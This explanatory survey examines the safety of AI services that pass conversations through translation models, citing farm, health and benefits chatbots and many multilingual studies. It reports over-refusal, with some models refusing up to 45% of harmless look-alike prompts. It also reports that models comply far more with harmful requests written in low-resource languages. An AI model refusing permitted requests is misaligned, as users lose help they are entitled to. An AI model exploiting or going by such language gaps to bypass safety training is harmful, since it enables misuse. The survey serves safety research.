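# Safety of AI pipelines that pass conversations through a translation model

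## How a translated conversation with an AI model works

In many AI services for people who do not write English, a translation model turns the user's message into English, a language model answers in English, and a translation model turns the answer into the user's language. Farm-advice lines in Kenya, a chatbot for government benefits in India and some office software work this way. This arrangement raises its own safety question because developers train and test their language models' refusals, warnings and expressions of doubt largely in English, but users see these only after another model, built for a different purpose, has rewritten them.

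The *answering model* writes the reply, and the *translation layer*, which may be one model or several, translates between the answering model and the user. *Inbound translation* converts the user's message into the *pivot language*, the language the answering model works in (usually English). *Outbound translation* converts the reply back into the user's language.

### One question, from phone call to spoken answer

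Between late 2023 and early 2025, five teams in the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) Initiative built farm-advice services for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The Gates Foundation paid for the work and the German development agency GIZ ran it. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design the teams shared and follows an imagined caller through it.

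The rains are late, and a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones to ask in Swahili when she should plant. A speech-recognition model transcribes her question, and a translation model translates the transcript into English. The next steps all happen in English. A classifier labels the question as one about beans that needs weather data, and the system requests a forecast from an outside provider. The language model receives the question and the forecast, finds planting advice and calendars for beans in a collection of documents, and writes a reply. The translation model translates the reply into Swahili, and a speech-synthesis model reads it aloud. The farmer hears the recording 5 to 8 seconds after she asked.

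Looking up documents and adding them to the model's input is called retrieval-augmented generation. Most of the AIEP teams relied on it, with collections of dozens to more than a hundred sources, often manuals from research institutes. It gives the builders some control over what the model draws on, but Collis and colleagues warn that it "is not a full safety mechanism", since the search can fetch the wrong passage and the model can still make things up.

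Jugalbandi, an Indian chatbot for government assistance, follows almost the same sequence. Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access* describes a 2023 pilot in a village in Haryana. A villager sends a text or voice message over WhatsApp. AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, supplied the speech recognition and trained the translation model, which belongs to Bhashini, the government's language platform. One of OpenAI's GPT models, running on Microsoft's cloud, retrieves details of the relevant benefit. The system then translates the answer back into Hindi and converts it to speech for the listener. The translator and the answering model came from different organisations, neither of which had built its model specifically to work with the other's.

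### Why builders translate

One reason for using a translation model is that most good, current agricultural information exists only in English, according to Collis and colleagues. Descriptions of Indian government programmes are also usually in English, a language that 11% of the population speaks. But English sources don't by themselves require a separate translator, because a multilingual model can read an English document and reply in Spanish. Two AIEP partners, Viamo and Sahaj, built a multilingual retrieval system so that they could use Swahili material.

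A better reason to translate is that many models are poor at *low-resource* languages, which have little digital text on which to train a model. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case, Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. They gave several OpenAI models a multiple-choice knowledge test in English, in Inuktitut, and in Inuktitut translated into English by their own translator. Accuracy was more than 50% lower in Inuktitut than in English. Translating first recovered part of the loss, with reported gains of 14.6% for GPT-4o and 11.5% for GPT-5. The test covers only translation into English, since a multiple-choice answer needs no translating back. In *Kissan-Dost*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a farm chatbot in Pakistan that takes questions in Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi. They say they convert every non-English question to English because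 multilingual models often reason more reliably in it.

How much translating into English helps depends on the model and the language. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) found that a Llama model judged 18% of Romanian claims correctly, 51% after machine translation into English, and 80% when the material was originally in English. But *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models did better on questions in the original language than on English translations of them, in every language tested. It attributes the stronger results for English in earlier work partly to general knowledge being better documented in English. The case for translating first is therefore doubtful for a strong model and a widely spoken language, but not for Inuktitut.

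Translation is also convenient because builders can buy or borrow it. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) describes an Indian farm chatbot that sends Hindi questions through Google's translation service, chosen partly because it was easy to connect, and runs every later step on English text alone. In the AIEP project, the last team to join sped up its work considerably because one of its partners could reuse components it had already developed, partly with another team.

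### Asking the model directly

A system can instead send the user's own words to a multilingual model, which replies in the same language. ServiceNow offers customers both designs for its business-software assistant, according to its manual, *Multilingual service for Now Assist*. For example, the software sends a message in Spanish straight to the model, which answers in Spanish, but it translates a message in Slovenian into English first and then translates the reply back. When a customer switches on both designs, the software sends messages directly to the model in the languages the model supports and translates only the rest.

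Some designs fall in between, such as a prompt in *No One Fits All* (2026) that tells a single model to translate a question into English and then answer its own translation in the same response. A model may also do something similar internally without being told to translate. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) builds on evidence that multilingual models process text in a form close to English in their middle layers and switch to the target language only near the end. That step can fail like any other translation. In both cases, the model that answers still has the user's original words in its input, which it would not have in a pipeline of separate models.

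Collis and colleagues expect some merging of translation and reasoning. They write that the best language models can already combine the two for languages such as Swahili and Hindi, and that their teams were testing this, mainly to save time. By their count, a spoken exchange needs at least four model calls, each of which adds delay. They think the merger will reach some users much later than others, because language models still perform poorly in very low-resource languages, which are often spoken by the farmers who are hardest to reach.

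Separate translators were still in ordinary use in 2026, especially for smaller languages. A version of ServiceNow's *Microsoft Azure OEM for Dynamic Translation in Now Assist* updated in May describes the full route into English and back through Microsoft's translator. In August, the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reported more than 3 million downloads of a farm chatbot in Maharashtra that translates a question "if needed" before it searches for an answer. India's government also keeps adding to the supply of ready-made parts. Digital India announced an open-source set of voice components on the Bhashini platform that year, with AI4Bharat among the partners. An October paper, *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026), is weaker evidence. Its tutor translates Mandarin questions into English to use GPT-4, which the paper describes as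 state-of-the-art, so the design is probably some years older than the paper. None of these sources gives a market share.

### Two kinds of translator

A *dedicated translator* is a model trained only to translate, using pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. It takes no instructions and outputs a translation of whatever text it receives. Zamir and colleagues trained two for Inuktitut, one for each direction, on debates from Nunavut's legislature, children's books, news articles and machine-generated sentence pairs.

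The other option is a general language model with an instruction to translate. *Multilingual VLM Training* (2025) includes such a prompt, which tells the model to translate everything into French, "even questions and orders", and adds, "Do not answer questions I ask, only translate them." The instruction is there because general language models also answer questions, and they sometimes answer or refuse a text they were supposed to translate. Outbound translation can work this way too. In *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts* (2026), a Nigerian study assistant writes its answer in English, and a language model then translates it into Pidgin.

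Doss (2025), in *Announcing a new Azure AI Translator API (Public Preview)*, compares dedicated translation models with language models for Microsoft's customers. The dedicated models are much faster and more predictable, which suits live conversation. Language models write more natural sentences and can follow requests about tone or grammatical gender, but they are slower, and Doss recommends them for work that a person will review. In its June documentation, Microsoft (2026) still made the dedicated model the default, with a language model such as GPT-5.4 as an option.

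Whether a dedicated translation model or a general-purpose language model translates better depends on the language. For Inuktitut, the dedicated models are much better. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Translating into English, GPT-5 averaged 14.8 even with five worked examples in its prompt, compared with 29.2 for Microsoft's translator and 32.8 for the one Zamir and colleagues built. Translating out of English, the same three scored 5.6, 11.9 and 16.3. BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, so the lower scores do not by themselves prove that translation out of English is worse. Ali and colleagues compared five language models as translators on a scale from 0 to 1, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.81 for Urdu but 0.00 for Punjabi.

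The AIEP paper uses "dedicated" more loosely, to mean any separate translation component, and notes that some of its teams' translators were language models.

### Terms and notation

A *refusal* is a reply that declines a request for safety or policy reasons, such as "I can't help you poison a well." A reply such as "I don't know when the rain will come" is not a refusal, because it only states that the model lacks the information. *Over-refusal* is refusing a harmless request, such as a request to explain how to kill aphids.

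A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" in "Your beans may have rust". A *strengthener*, such as "definitely", makes a claim stronger.

A *guardrail* is a separate classifier that labels requests or replies as safe or unsafe. It might label the question about the well unsafe and block it before the answering model receives it. In a translated conversation, the guardrail's position matters because it reads Swahili on the user's side of the translator and English on the other side.

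*Meaning drift* is a change in what a text says or implies between the source and its translation. If "You should see a doctor today" comes out as "You could see a doctor today", the sentence is still fluent, but the advice has become optional. A common way to look for drift is *round-trip translation*, which means translating a text into another language and back, then comparing the result with the original.

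The whole pipeline fits in one line of notation. Let u be the text of the user's message, T1 the inbound translation, M the answering model and T2 the outbound translation. Then:

- the answering model receives T1(u);
- it writes the reply M(T1(u));
- the user reads T2(M(T1(u))).

In a voice service, u is the transcript, which may already contain mistakes. The notation leaves out the retrieved documents and weather forecasts that M may receive with the question.

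The central difficulty is that M receives only T1(u), not the user's original message u, and the user reads only T2's translation of M's reply. If T1 drops a detail that would have made M cautious, M has no way to recover it. If T2 weakens a careful warning from M, the user has nothing to compare it with. In an ordinary conversation, a misunderstanding often shows in the reply and the user can correct it, but here the correction has to pass through the same translator that may have caused the misunderstanding.

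T2 also usually lacks context. Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, call the standard design "structurally lossy" because its last stage receives only the English answer. One of their examples is a Malay question about the food with which Malays usually break the Ramadan fast. The English answer, "Dates", was right, but the outbound translator produced *tarikh*, a calendar date. Translating there and back still beat asking the model directly in most settings with the three models they tested, all small or fairly old, and they do not conclude that people should stop building such pipelines.

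The problem also occurs outside translation. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) studied chains of language-model calls in which each stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output, and measured accuracy losses of up to 40 points at the handoffs between stages. Those stages condensed and restated problems, so the figure does not apply to translators, but the cause is the same: a later stage cannot use what an earlier one left out.

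A developer who tests M's safety on English prompts learns how M responds to English written by people. In the pipeline, M instead receives English produced by T1, and the user reads M's response only after T2 has translated it. A good score for M alone is therefore evidence about only one of the three functions in T2(M(T1(u))).

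## Ordinary questions mistranslated on the way in

Inbound translation can turn one harmless question into another, so the answering model answers the wrong question. Collis and colleagues trace one such case in the AIEP services. Hindi speakers may pronounce "mushroom" as *mushraum*. The speech-recognition model transcribed this as *machchharon*, a similar-sounding Hindi word for mosquitoes. The translation model put "mosquitoes" into the English question, so the system searched for the wrong thing and gave an irrelevant reply.

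The translator received the Hindi word for mosquitoes and translated it correctly, so a test of the translator alone would have missed the problem. The English question also gave the answering model no sign of an error, because people do ask about mosquitoes.

In the other AIEP case, translators confused paddy with money. The Hindi word for paddy, or rice in the field, is *dhaan*, but it is also spelled *dhan*, which looks like the word for money. Google's and Bhashini's translators, which Collis and colleagues count among the best available, turned some of these spellings into "money". "How do I protect my paddy from flooding?" could then reach the answering model as a question about protecting money. Collis and colleagues write that such words are common in farming but uncommon in the general use of language technology, which may be why good translators still get them wrong. They give no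 error rate for either case.

### The ASHABot pilot

Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, are community health workers in India who mainly look after mothers and young children. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions in Hindi, by text or voice. The bot searches documents chosen by doctors, and GPT-4 writes a reply from what the search finds. If the documents contain no answer, the bot replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to the nurse-midwives who supervise the ASHAs.

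Between March and May 2024, field workers from Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit, tried the bot with 374 questions. They marked 273 replies as accurate and complete, 17 as accurate but incomplete, and 9 as inaccurate. The other 75, a fifth of the total, were "I don't know". Three of the nine inaccurate replies came from inconsistencies in government documents, so language errors can explain at most six. Ramjee and colleagues attribute the "I don't know" replies mainly to translation and transcription, but don't give a breakdown. In one example, the translator turned "ASHA", the health workers' job title, into "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi.

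They then gave GPT-4 the questions in three forms. The bot replied "I don't know" 32 times with only the original Hindi, 35 times with only the English translation, and 32 times with both. They do not say how many questions they used.

A difference of three is weak evidence. If the same questions were used each time, the best case for Hindi is that exactly three changed result, all in its favour, and three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. The evidence would be weaker still if other questions had changed in the opposite direction. The test also counted only "I don't know" replies, so one form of input could have produced more wrong answers undetected. Hindi alone did as well as both versions together, so there is no sign that adding the English helped.

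Ramjee and colleagues gave GPT-4 both the original question and its English translation, and they credit this choice for the bot's recovery from an error in the later field trial. A health worker asked by voice about a baby's slow breathing, and the speech-recognition model wrote *saas* (mother-in-law) instead of *saans* (breath). The bot replied that the question seemed to contain a translation error and asked whether she meant slow breathing. The Hindi text contained the mistake too, but *saas* and *saans* look almost the same in Hindi, unlike "mother-in-law" and "breath" in English. GPT-4 could therefore work out the intended word more easily with the Hindi in its input and a newborn in the question.

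A false "I don't know" does less harm than wrong medical advice, but it still leaves someone without an answer. In the field trial, which gave the bot to 20 ASHAs for about three and a half months, it replied "I don't know" to 264 of 1,612 clinical questions. The nurse-midwives agreed on an answer to only 19 questions, and those answers arrived more than two days later on average. When the bot failed on a voice message, it showed the health worker its transcript, and some of them saw that the transcript was wrong. A few stopped asking critical questions by voice. One asked her supervisor in person which vaccine to give because she feared that a misunderstanding would lead her to give the wrong one.

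A related chatbot gives a rougher idea of the effect of language errors. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...*, followed 318 cataract patients and their companions for 24 weeks at a hospital in Bangalore. The bot replied "I don't know" to 18.64% of questions in Indian languages and 26.74% of voice questions, which they attribute to the limits of translation and transcription. It gave the same reply to 9.30% of all medical questions and 23.25% of questions about appointments and insurance. 9.30% is therefore too low a baseline, and the combined rate of about 13% is a fairer one. The voice figure is uncertain because only 94 messages were voice recordings.

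### Causes and likely results

A mistranslated question can lead to a wrong answer, a false "I don't know", an over-refusal or a missed emergency. The result depends largely on whether the mistranslated question still makes sense. If it comes out as a question about mosquitoes, it does, and the bot answers it. A question about the duties of a "hope" matches no document, so a bot that answers only from its documents will probably reply "I don't know". Few studies tracked an error through to the reply, so the likely results in the table are mostly inferences.

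| Cause | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "medicine" becomes "claim" | Wrong answer if the sentence still makes sense, otherwise a false "I don't know" |
| Spelling variants | "paddy" becomes "money" | Wrong answer or false "I don't know" |
| Names and acronyms | "ASHA" becomes "hope" | False "I don't know" |
| Ambiguous words | "medicine" becomes "pesticide" | Wrong answer, sometimes an over-refusal |
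| Lost negation | "isn't feeding" becomes "is feeding" | Wrong answer, or a missed emergency if the message describes a symptom |
| Idioms | "pain in the heart" becomes a cardiac complaint | Missed emergency if the phrase expresses despair |

The best evidence comes from speech recognition. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) examines recordings from FarmerChat, one of the services in the AIEP project. The most common error was *davā* (medicine or pesticide) transcribed as *dāvā* (a claim), which happened 335 times. "Fertiliser" became "food" 194 times, and "seed" became "in-between" 153 times. In 88 cases "transplant" became "stop", which could reverse the advice a farmer receives.

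Singh and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether one commercial recogniser had kept the farmer's point. The recogniser lost the point entirely in 6% of the quietest recordings and 10% of the noisiest, and lost part of it in another 11% to 12%. About one recording in five has more than one speaker, often because a relative or an adviser is helping the farmer use the app, and the recogniser may mix their words into the question. The study did not test the resulting advice. But FarmerChat handles a garbled transcript exactly like a clean one, so, according to Singh and colleagues, it confidently answers a question nobody asked.

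The usual measure of speech recognition can obscure these errors because it gives a mistake in "the" the same weight as a mistake in a crop's name. In an earlier comparison that Singh and colleagues cite, the system with the fewest Hindi word errors ranked fifth when mistakes in farming words counted for more. A builder who picks the recogniser with the best general score may therefore choose one that works less well for farmers.

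Very short answers are also prone to errors. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a phone assistant for patients, gives the example of the Spanish *sí* ("yes"), which speech recognition can turn into the letter "C" or the English word "see". If a patient says *sí* when asked whether they still have chest pain, this error could cause the assistant to miss an emergency.

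Spelling variants may cause two components that work well separately to fail together. The AIEP teams built a speech recogniser for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, from farmers' recordings. It performed very well alone, but quality was much poorer once they added translation. Collis and colleagues suspect that the problem came from the marks Gikuyu writers put over *i* and *u*. Different recognisers wrote these marks differently, and the translators produced substantially different English depending on which marks they received. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, so the teams could not correct the transcripts to an official form.

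Questions with a garbled name or acronym tend to get the answer "I don't know" because the search often needs that word. ASHABot often transcribed Antara, an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna", and it turned BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, into "BCC". A nurse-midwife who received the BCC question ignored it, assuming that BCC was a vaccine she didn't know. When the bot wrote *bhajan*, a devotional song, instead of *vajan*, weight, her colleagues answered correctly after playing the original recording, which isn't available to an answering model that receives only text.

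Ambiguous words usually cause wrong answers. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a model that worked through a foreign-language problem in English and took "two letters to each" person to mean two letters in total. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a German translation similarly changed "every second glass" to "each additional glass". Models can sometimes recover. Another question in the same study had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", and most models worked out the right day from the rest of the question. These examples show that such errors can happen, but not how often they affect users' questions, because they come from school-style mathematics problems and the German error arose in translation from English.

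None of these studies counted over-refusals, but a mistranslation could cause one. For example, a parent might ask in Hindi how much *davā*, which can mean medicine or pesticide, to give a child. If the translation model chose "pesticide", the answering model would receive a question about poisoning a child and probably refuse. The parent would see no obvious reason for the refusal.

Older translators made worse mistakes. For *Global Readiness of Language Technology for Healthcare*, Mondal, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) asked native speakers to translate English questions about COVID-19 into 15 languages, then machine-translated test questions back into English for a classifier. A Sinhala question about hay fever came back as one about gonorrhoea. In another language, wearing a mask while swimming became wearing "fascist sanctions". With Microsoft's classifier, accuracy was almost the same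 for Hindi as for English, but 18% lower for Swahili and 77% lower for Gikuyu, for which the only translator they could find was a phone app. The gap between Hindi and Gikuyu is still visible in the AIEP project.

Losing a "not" in translation is dangerous because the sentence still reads fluently. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports an example of the opposite error, an added "not". In a multiple-choice test translated into Slovenian, the option "Not wrong, Wrong" became "Not wrong, not wrong", the same as the next option. Someone reading the test can notice the duplicate, but a parent who writes that her baby isn't feeding has no such clue that the translation says it is. The study checked test questions translated out of English, and its example doesn't show how often negation errors occur in users' messages.

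### Distress and emergencies

People often describe distress figuratively. *Sudanese refugees in Chad* records the expression *wajara galip*, "pain in the heart", for suffering. A word-for-word translation could prompt advice about heart disease and miss the despair. Sanford (2026), in *When a 'tired heart' gets lost in translation*, reports similar problems among older immigrants in American clinics. Mental-health staff and interpreters interviewed for *Exploring the use of translation technologies to overcome language barriers* (2026) said that idioms and indirect speech were particularly hard for translation tools. These accounts describe how the risk arises without measuring how large it is.

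Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure parts of this problem. None tests a full pipeline, from a real user's message entering the translator to the reply coming back.

How much meaning an idiom loses in translation depends heavily on the translator. Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost without translation*, collected 247 phrases that people in India use for four mood states, including depression and mania. Most came from self-identified mental-health professionals describing how patients talk. They converted each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checked whether phrases for the same mood grouped together. A score of 1 meant perfect grouping. The original phrases scored close to 0. English versions from a dedicated Indian translation service scored 0.11, those from Google's Gemini 0.60, and those from bilingual psychiatrists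 0.62.

Translation helped, but poor translations helped only a little. Gemini was instructed to preserve emotional content, while the dedicated translator could not take such instructions. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Sarvam-M, a language model tuned for Indian languages, had similar instructions and also scored only 0.11. The experiment shows whether moods remain distinguishable in English, but not whether an answering model would recognise a person at risk.

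Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*. They transcribed calls to Lebanon's suicide-prevention line, removed names, and translated the transcripts into English with a language model. They then trained models to identify high-risk callers, defined as those who mentioned a method, an intent or a plan. Translation did no visible harm. The main English model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test (89%), and the main Arabic model found 12 (67%).

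Two features of the study favour translation. The English models were trained on machine-translated calls, so they could learn to handle patterns in the translator's output, whereas an ordinary answering model has no such training. The researchers also dropped 29 of 438 calls because the translation was incomplete or badly formed. This made the comparison between the languages fair, but a live service cannot drop a caller whose message it fails to translate.

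Many Indians type their languages in Roman letters. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects models that label real WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn babies as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. Averaged over the four best models, 19.4% of emergencies in Roman letters were labelled "too vague", compared with 11.9% in native script, but only 15.3% were labelled "not an emergency", compared with 21.2%. The models recognised 65.4% of emergencies in Roman letters and 66.8% in native script, so Roman spelling changed the kind of mistake more than the number of missed emergencies. This change might help if a service asked a follow-up question whenever a message seemed vague.

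Khullar and colleagues also translated the messages into English first. This raised GPT-4o's score on Roman-letter messages from 75.9 to 78.9, and a Qwen model's from 70.5 to 77.1, on a 100-point measure that combines performance on all three labels. Converting the messages to native script worked slightly better, with scores of 80.1 and 78.0. For messages already in native script, translation lowered the scores by 0.6 points for GPT-4o and 3.1 for Qwen. Translation can evidently repair messy spelling, but it loses some detail.

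Another study shows why builders might still prefer English. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) machine-translated 100 short English disaster scenarios into 29 languages and asked a small Llama model how urgent each one was. It rated a major gas leak "Critical" in English, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. The study translated out of English, whereas a user's message would be translated into it, and the result could reflect poor translation, a model that reads Amharic badly, or both. Human readers of the Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi versions mostly gave ratings close to those for the English, so the urgency had largely survived in those languages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos consider translating everything into English before asking the model, but warn that mistranslations would then affect the rating.

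Even a perfect translation may change the advice a model gives. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* compared models' reactions to the same account of depression in Chinese and in English. When the account was in English, the models judged the depression more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. A Chinese speaker whose message is translated into English might therefore get more cautious advice than one who writes to the same model directly in Chinese.

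## Harmful requests and refusals when the model reads a translation

Translating a harmful request into English could make the answering model more likely to refuse it, because developers do most of their safety training in English. It could also make the model less likely to refuse, if the translator removes whatever would have prompted the refusal. Many studies have measured how refusals differ between languages, but far fewer have tested requests that were first translated into English.

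### Refusals in English and in other languages

The best argument for translating is that models can comply with far more harmful requests in languages such as Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, than in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three fairly small open models on 572 harmful prompts in 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.6% and 74.0%, and Gemma 2 9B with 0.4% and 56.6%. Compliance rates in most other languages were much closer to those in English. Llama complied with 3.5% of the prompts in German and 2.4% in Spanish, although the rate in Korean was 29.2%.

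The models' internal activity suggests a reason. Wang and colleagues found that refusal depends on nearly the same internal signal in every language they tested, but that outside English the models often fail to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A model that complies with a harmful request in Yoruba therefore has the mechanism to refuse, but often fails to identify the request as harmful. A good English translation would help it make that distinction.

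*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (October 2026) found equally large gaps in a somewhat bigger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

These are all older open models, and the gap is much smaller in the leading commercial ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated a multilingual safety test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within one percentage point of the rate in a group of widely used languages that included English. Translation can therefore improve little in those cases, though the test did not include Yoruba or Tajik.

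Some models are least safe in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, in ten languages. English had the highest failure rate in 22 of them, 16 of which were versions of xAI's Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the lower Bengali rate, since a check found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

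The broadest comparison is *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026). It tests harmful prompts in English, in translation, and in localized versions that refer to real groups, events or institutions in the target culture. The table shows the percentage of prompts that received an unsafe answer in one of the paper's two test sets, which covers 44 languages.

| Model | Original English | Translated | Localized |
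|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 3.2 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 4.3 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 2.8 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The first four models failed 2.4 to 4.4 times as often on translated prompts as on the English originals. Llama failed most often in English, and on the other test set its failure rate was 13.0% in English and 5.3% after translation. Gemma failed more often on translated prompts in the table's set but more often on English prompts in the other. The translated prompts differed from the originals in more than language because some were paraphrases, which caused more failures than direct translations on the set in the table.

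A builder therefore can't assume that English is the safe choice. Translating requests into English would put them in a language where Olmo fails less, but in the language where Llama-3.3-70B fails most. GPT-OSS has the low failure rates at the bottom of the table, but it also refused 32% to 45% of the harmless prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues built to resemble the harmful ones.

An older result suggests that thinking in English can make a model safer even without a separate translator. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ChatGPT became safer in other languages when researchers told it to think in English before replying in the user's language. However, ChatGPT could still read the user's original words, as in the single-model designs described earlier.

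### What the translator may lose

All these comparisons used English prompts translated into other languages. The results for the translated prompts show how a model behaves when it reads Yoruba or Tajik directly, and the English results show what a pipeline could achieve with a perfect translator.

A translation model may soften a harmful request. If it replaces a word for hurting someone with a vaguer one, such as "deal with", the model that answers has less reason to refuse. How often this happens probably depends on the type of harm. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) translated harmful prompts from English into five Indian languages and found that some kinds of harm survived almost intact, while others became distorted or disappeared. Researchers can catch such changes before a test. Annotators did this for *AfriGuard* (2026), a set of safety prompts in African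 languages, by checking Google's translations for changes in safe or unsafe intent, but nobody checks live conversations this way.

Cultural references may also disappear. The harmful part of a message can be a local slur or the name of an armed group, and a translator may replace it with a neutral word or copy a name that the answering model doesn't recognize. Such references affect whether models fail, but not in a consistent direction. In the October comparison, localized prompts caused fewer failures than ordinary translations in most models. But when Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the references, the local and general versions caused failures on partly different requests. Zhang and colleagues also found culturally specific prompts that were unusually hard for models in one language, even though native speakers judged the translation perfect.

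Finally, translated English can be unnatural, and safety training may not cover it well. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They used Google Translate to translate 370 harmful English prompts into languages such as Japanese, Finnish or Arabic and back into English. Five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek then responded to both the original and the translated versions.

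The average refusal rate hardly changed, at 81.7% for the original prompts and 80.9% for the round-trip translations. The share of unsafe answers fell slightly, from 12.4% to 11.1%. This evidence suggests that machine-translated English does not generally make models less likely to refuse.

Answers to individual prompts changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. Besides round-trip translation, Zhou and colleagues tried three other versions of each prompt, two of them partly or wholly in Chinese. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the prompts that were safe in the original wording got an unsafe answer in at least one of the four new versions. In a similar test with harmless prompts, 6% to 18% were newly refused. These ranges overstate the effect of round-trip translation, since they count a change in any of the four versions. Random variation alone does not explain the changes,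 because repeating the original prompts five times never changed the safety label in the two models checked. A small difference in how the translator words a request can therefore determine whether the model refuses it, even when the request is harmless.

The test is still easier than real inbound translation. Its prompts began as clear English sentences and passed through languages with good machine translation. A message in Yoruba, with the spelling and speech-recognition errors described earlier, would probably lose more in translation.

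### Translated web pages

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* that models that use web pages refused less often after translation, but the translated text was not the user's request. They gave ten models harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would directly help with it. A model could decline at once, or fetch the page and then decide how to answer.

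In one part of the study, the researchers kept the requests in English and translated only the pages, into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. Four of the models were closed-weight, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service. In answers given after fetching the page, their refusal rate fell from 49.1% with English pages to 43.2% with translated ones.

The closed-weight models refused less often when the pages were translated, but they did not give more harmful help. Harmful answers also fell, from 45.2% with English pages to 42.7% with translated pages. Replies citing difficulty with the page's language rose instead, from none with English pages to 9.0% with translated pages.

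The results for open models were mixed. In the four smallest, refusals fell from 21.6% to 14.1% with translated pages. Harmful answers rose from 68.9% to 74.0% when all answers were pooled, but fell by 0.9 points when each model counted equally. The two larger open models refused slightly more often with translated pages, 33.4% compared with 31.6%, but they ran under different length limits for translated and untranslated pages. An automated classifier sorted the answers into refusals and other categories, and no person checked its labels.

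This experiment therefore provides little evidence about inbound translation. It is closer to a chatbot receiving an English question and retrieving a Hindi document.

In another part of the study, Nawal and colleagues translated the requests, again out of English, into six other languages and kept the pages in English. The models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages, on average. The closed-weight models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. They were therefore worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo, which again favours giving them English.

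*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) found no such consistent effect when models used tools to carry out longer illicit tasks. Qwen3-Next scored 67.9% for completing the tasks in English and between 67.1% and 73.4% in French, Hindi and Telugu. Gemini 3 Flash stayed within two points of its English score.

The language of the answer may also matter. A pipeline normally has the model answer in English, which was safer for closed-weight models in the web-page study. With English requests and translated pages, harm was 50.3% when these models had to answer in English and 57.4% when they had to use the page's language, with most of the difference in Chinese and Hindi. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports the opposite from a narrow test in Punjabi, where requiring English answers increased harmful compliance.

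### Calculating the refusal rate

A simple calculation shows how much a translator's errors can matter. Let *p* be the share of harmful requests that keep their harmful intent in translation, *r* the share of those that the model refuses, and *q* the share it refuses among requests that have lost their intent. The total refusal rate is then:

p × r + (1 − p) × q

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of harmful requests keep their intent in translation, and that the model refuses 98% of those and 5% of the rest. It then refuses 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.887, or 88.7%, of all the harmful requests. This is more than nine points below 98%, even though the model refuses clearly harmful English as reliably as it did in its developer's tests.

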